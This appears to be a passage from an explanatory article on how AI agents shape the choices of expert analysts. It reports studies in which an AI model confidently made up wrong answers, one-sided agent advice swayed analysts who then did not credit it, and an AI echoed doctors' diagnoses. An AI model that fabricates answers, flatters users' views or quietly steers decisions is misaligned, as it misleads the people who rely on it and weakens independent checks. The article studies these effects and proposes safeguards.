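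### What the analysts said about their own work

Only 15% of the analysts mentioned the agent in their explanations, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who followed the agent on every choice were as confident as the others.

When asked why they measured yield per hectare, people normally give a reason rather than name whoever suggested it, so analysts who didn't mention the agent were not necessarily being dishonest or forgetful. But readers of the report see an expert's reasoning and take it for an independent judgement.

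Experts misjudge such influence even when no AI is involved. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices of houses. The altered prices swayed estate agents with years of experience as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

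Transcripts of the work can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a program to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do and which approach to take) to people. That figure is based on who made each decision in the conversation, so it can't show whether the same person would have decided differently with an agent that leaned the other way. The coin flip in the trial was meant to test this.

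### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

The Greenfields researchers thought that many analysts had no opinion on a choice until the agent offered one. Experiments published in July 2026 suggest that being offered an answer makes people less willing to admit they don't have one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions each about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer.

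The researchers picked details that online text seldom mentions, so that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. The model was wrong almost every time. The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining had no effect on pay.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money | AI, with money |
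|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2: people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the money at every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always on the screen | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People with the AI gave more answers and got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers where people would have given none.

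Monetary gains and losses helped somewhat in the third experiment. People facing them asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27 and declined more often, and the accuracy of the group with AI rose from 11% to 16%. But based on the averages, someone with access to the AI still lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for someone without it.

Contrary to Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction, access to the AI did not weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline. In the third experiment, money raised the rate of declining by nine points without the AI and six with it, but the difference between those increases was not significant.

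These accuracy figures don't measure how often an ordinary assistant misleads people, because the researchers chose the questions to make the AI fail. Some stronger models often got the same questions right, apart from the hardest one. The participants' behaviour may also have been more sensible than it looks. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants who thought the AI's chance was higher than that had good reason to pass on its answer, and their mistake was overestimating its reliability. Another possible explanation is that fluent answers made people forget their doubts, and the experiments can't show which is correct. The researchers also didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

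### The same leanings in many teams

Outside the trial, agents aren't randomly assigned a side, but they still tend to choose some options over others. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs on the Greenfields task. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that many teams using the same model could reach a false consensus, and that this could make research meant to check AI for safety less independent.

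As a rough illustration, suppose that analysts working without the agent would split evenly between two options on each of the four choices. Two teams would then agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both teams use an agent with the same preferences and each follows it on 86% of choices, they agree on any one choice 76% of the time and on all four 33% of the time. A board that commissioned reports from both teams might take the second as confirmation of the first, much as commanders may have done with matching tracks from two Patriot batteries.

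This probably exaggerates the problem. Analysts who learned from the same textbooks don't split evenly to begin with, and an agent that isn't told to take a side may argue less insistently. Shared conventions also make results easier to compare. Still, analysts can debate a convention only if they know they share it.

### Asking first and arguing both sides

The researchers propose that agents either ask for the expert's view before giving their own or make the best case for each option, but the trial tested neither approach.

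Asking analysts for their view first would at least leave a record of where the agent changed their minds. It looks like weak protection, since 60% of analysts who had taken a side abandoned it when the agent disagreed. It could also backfire if the agent adopts whatever view it hears, as the AI did with doctors' diagnoses. KIberblick advises noting one's own leaning before writing the prompt. If analysts keep the note private, the agent can't copy it. They should also feel free to write "no view", which would have been useful to know in this task.

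Having the agent argue both sides addresses the problem more directly, since its influence came from making the case for only one option. Miller's experiments with house prices give this idea some support: people made better decisions when they saw evidence for and against every answer. But an agent that prefers one option may write a stronger case for it without anyone noticing. Repeating the trial with agents that argue both sides but still secretly favor one option would show whether the 72-point effect shrinks.

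Experts can also give the agent fewer decisions to make. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-5.2 analysed whether an exposure affected the risk of disease. Its conclusions differed by 88 percentage points depending on whether the description of the exposure matched what the model already expected. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also identified the measurements taken after the exposure. This gap is still large, and the method only works for users who already know the right analysis.

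Turner, a data scientist, wants agents to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Before signing an analysis, Turner also wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. For Greenfields, four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run them all in little extra time. If the service passed the board's threshold in 15 of them, it would hardly matter whose preferences had shaped the report. If it passed only when the analysis measured yield per hectare, the analyst could tell the board and ask what it had meant by productivity.
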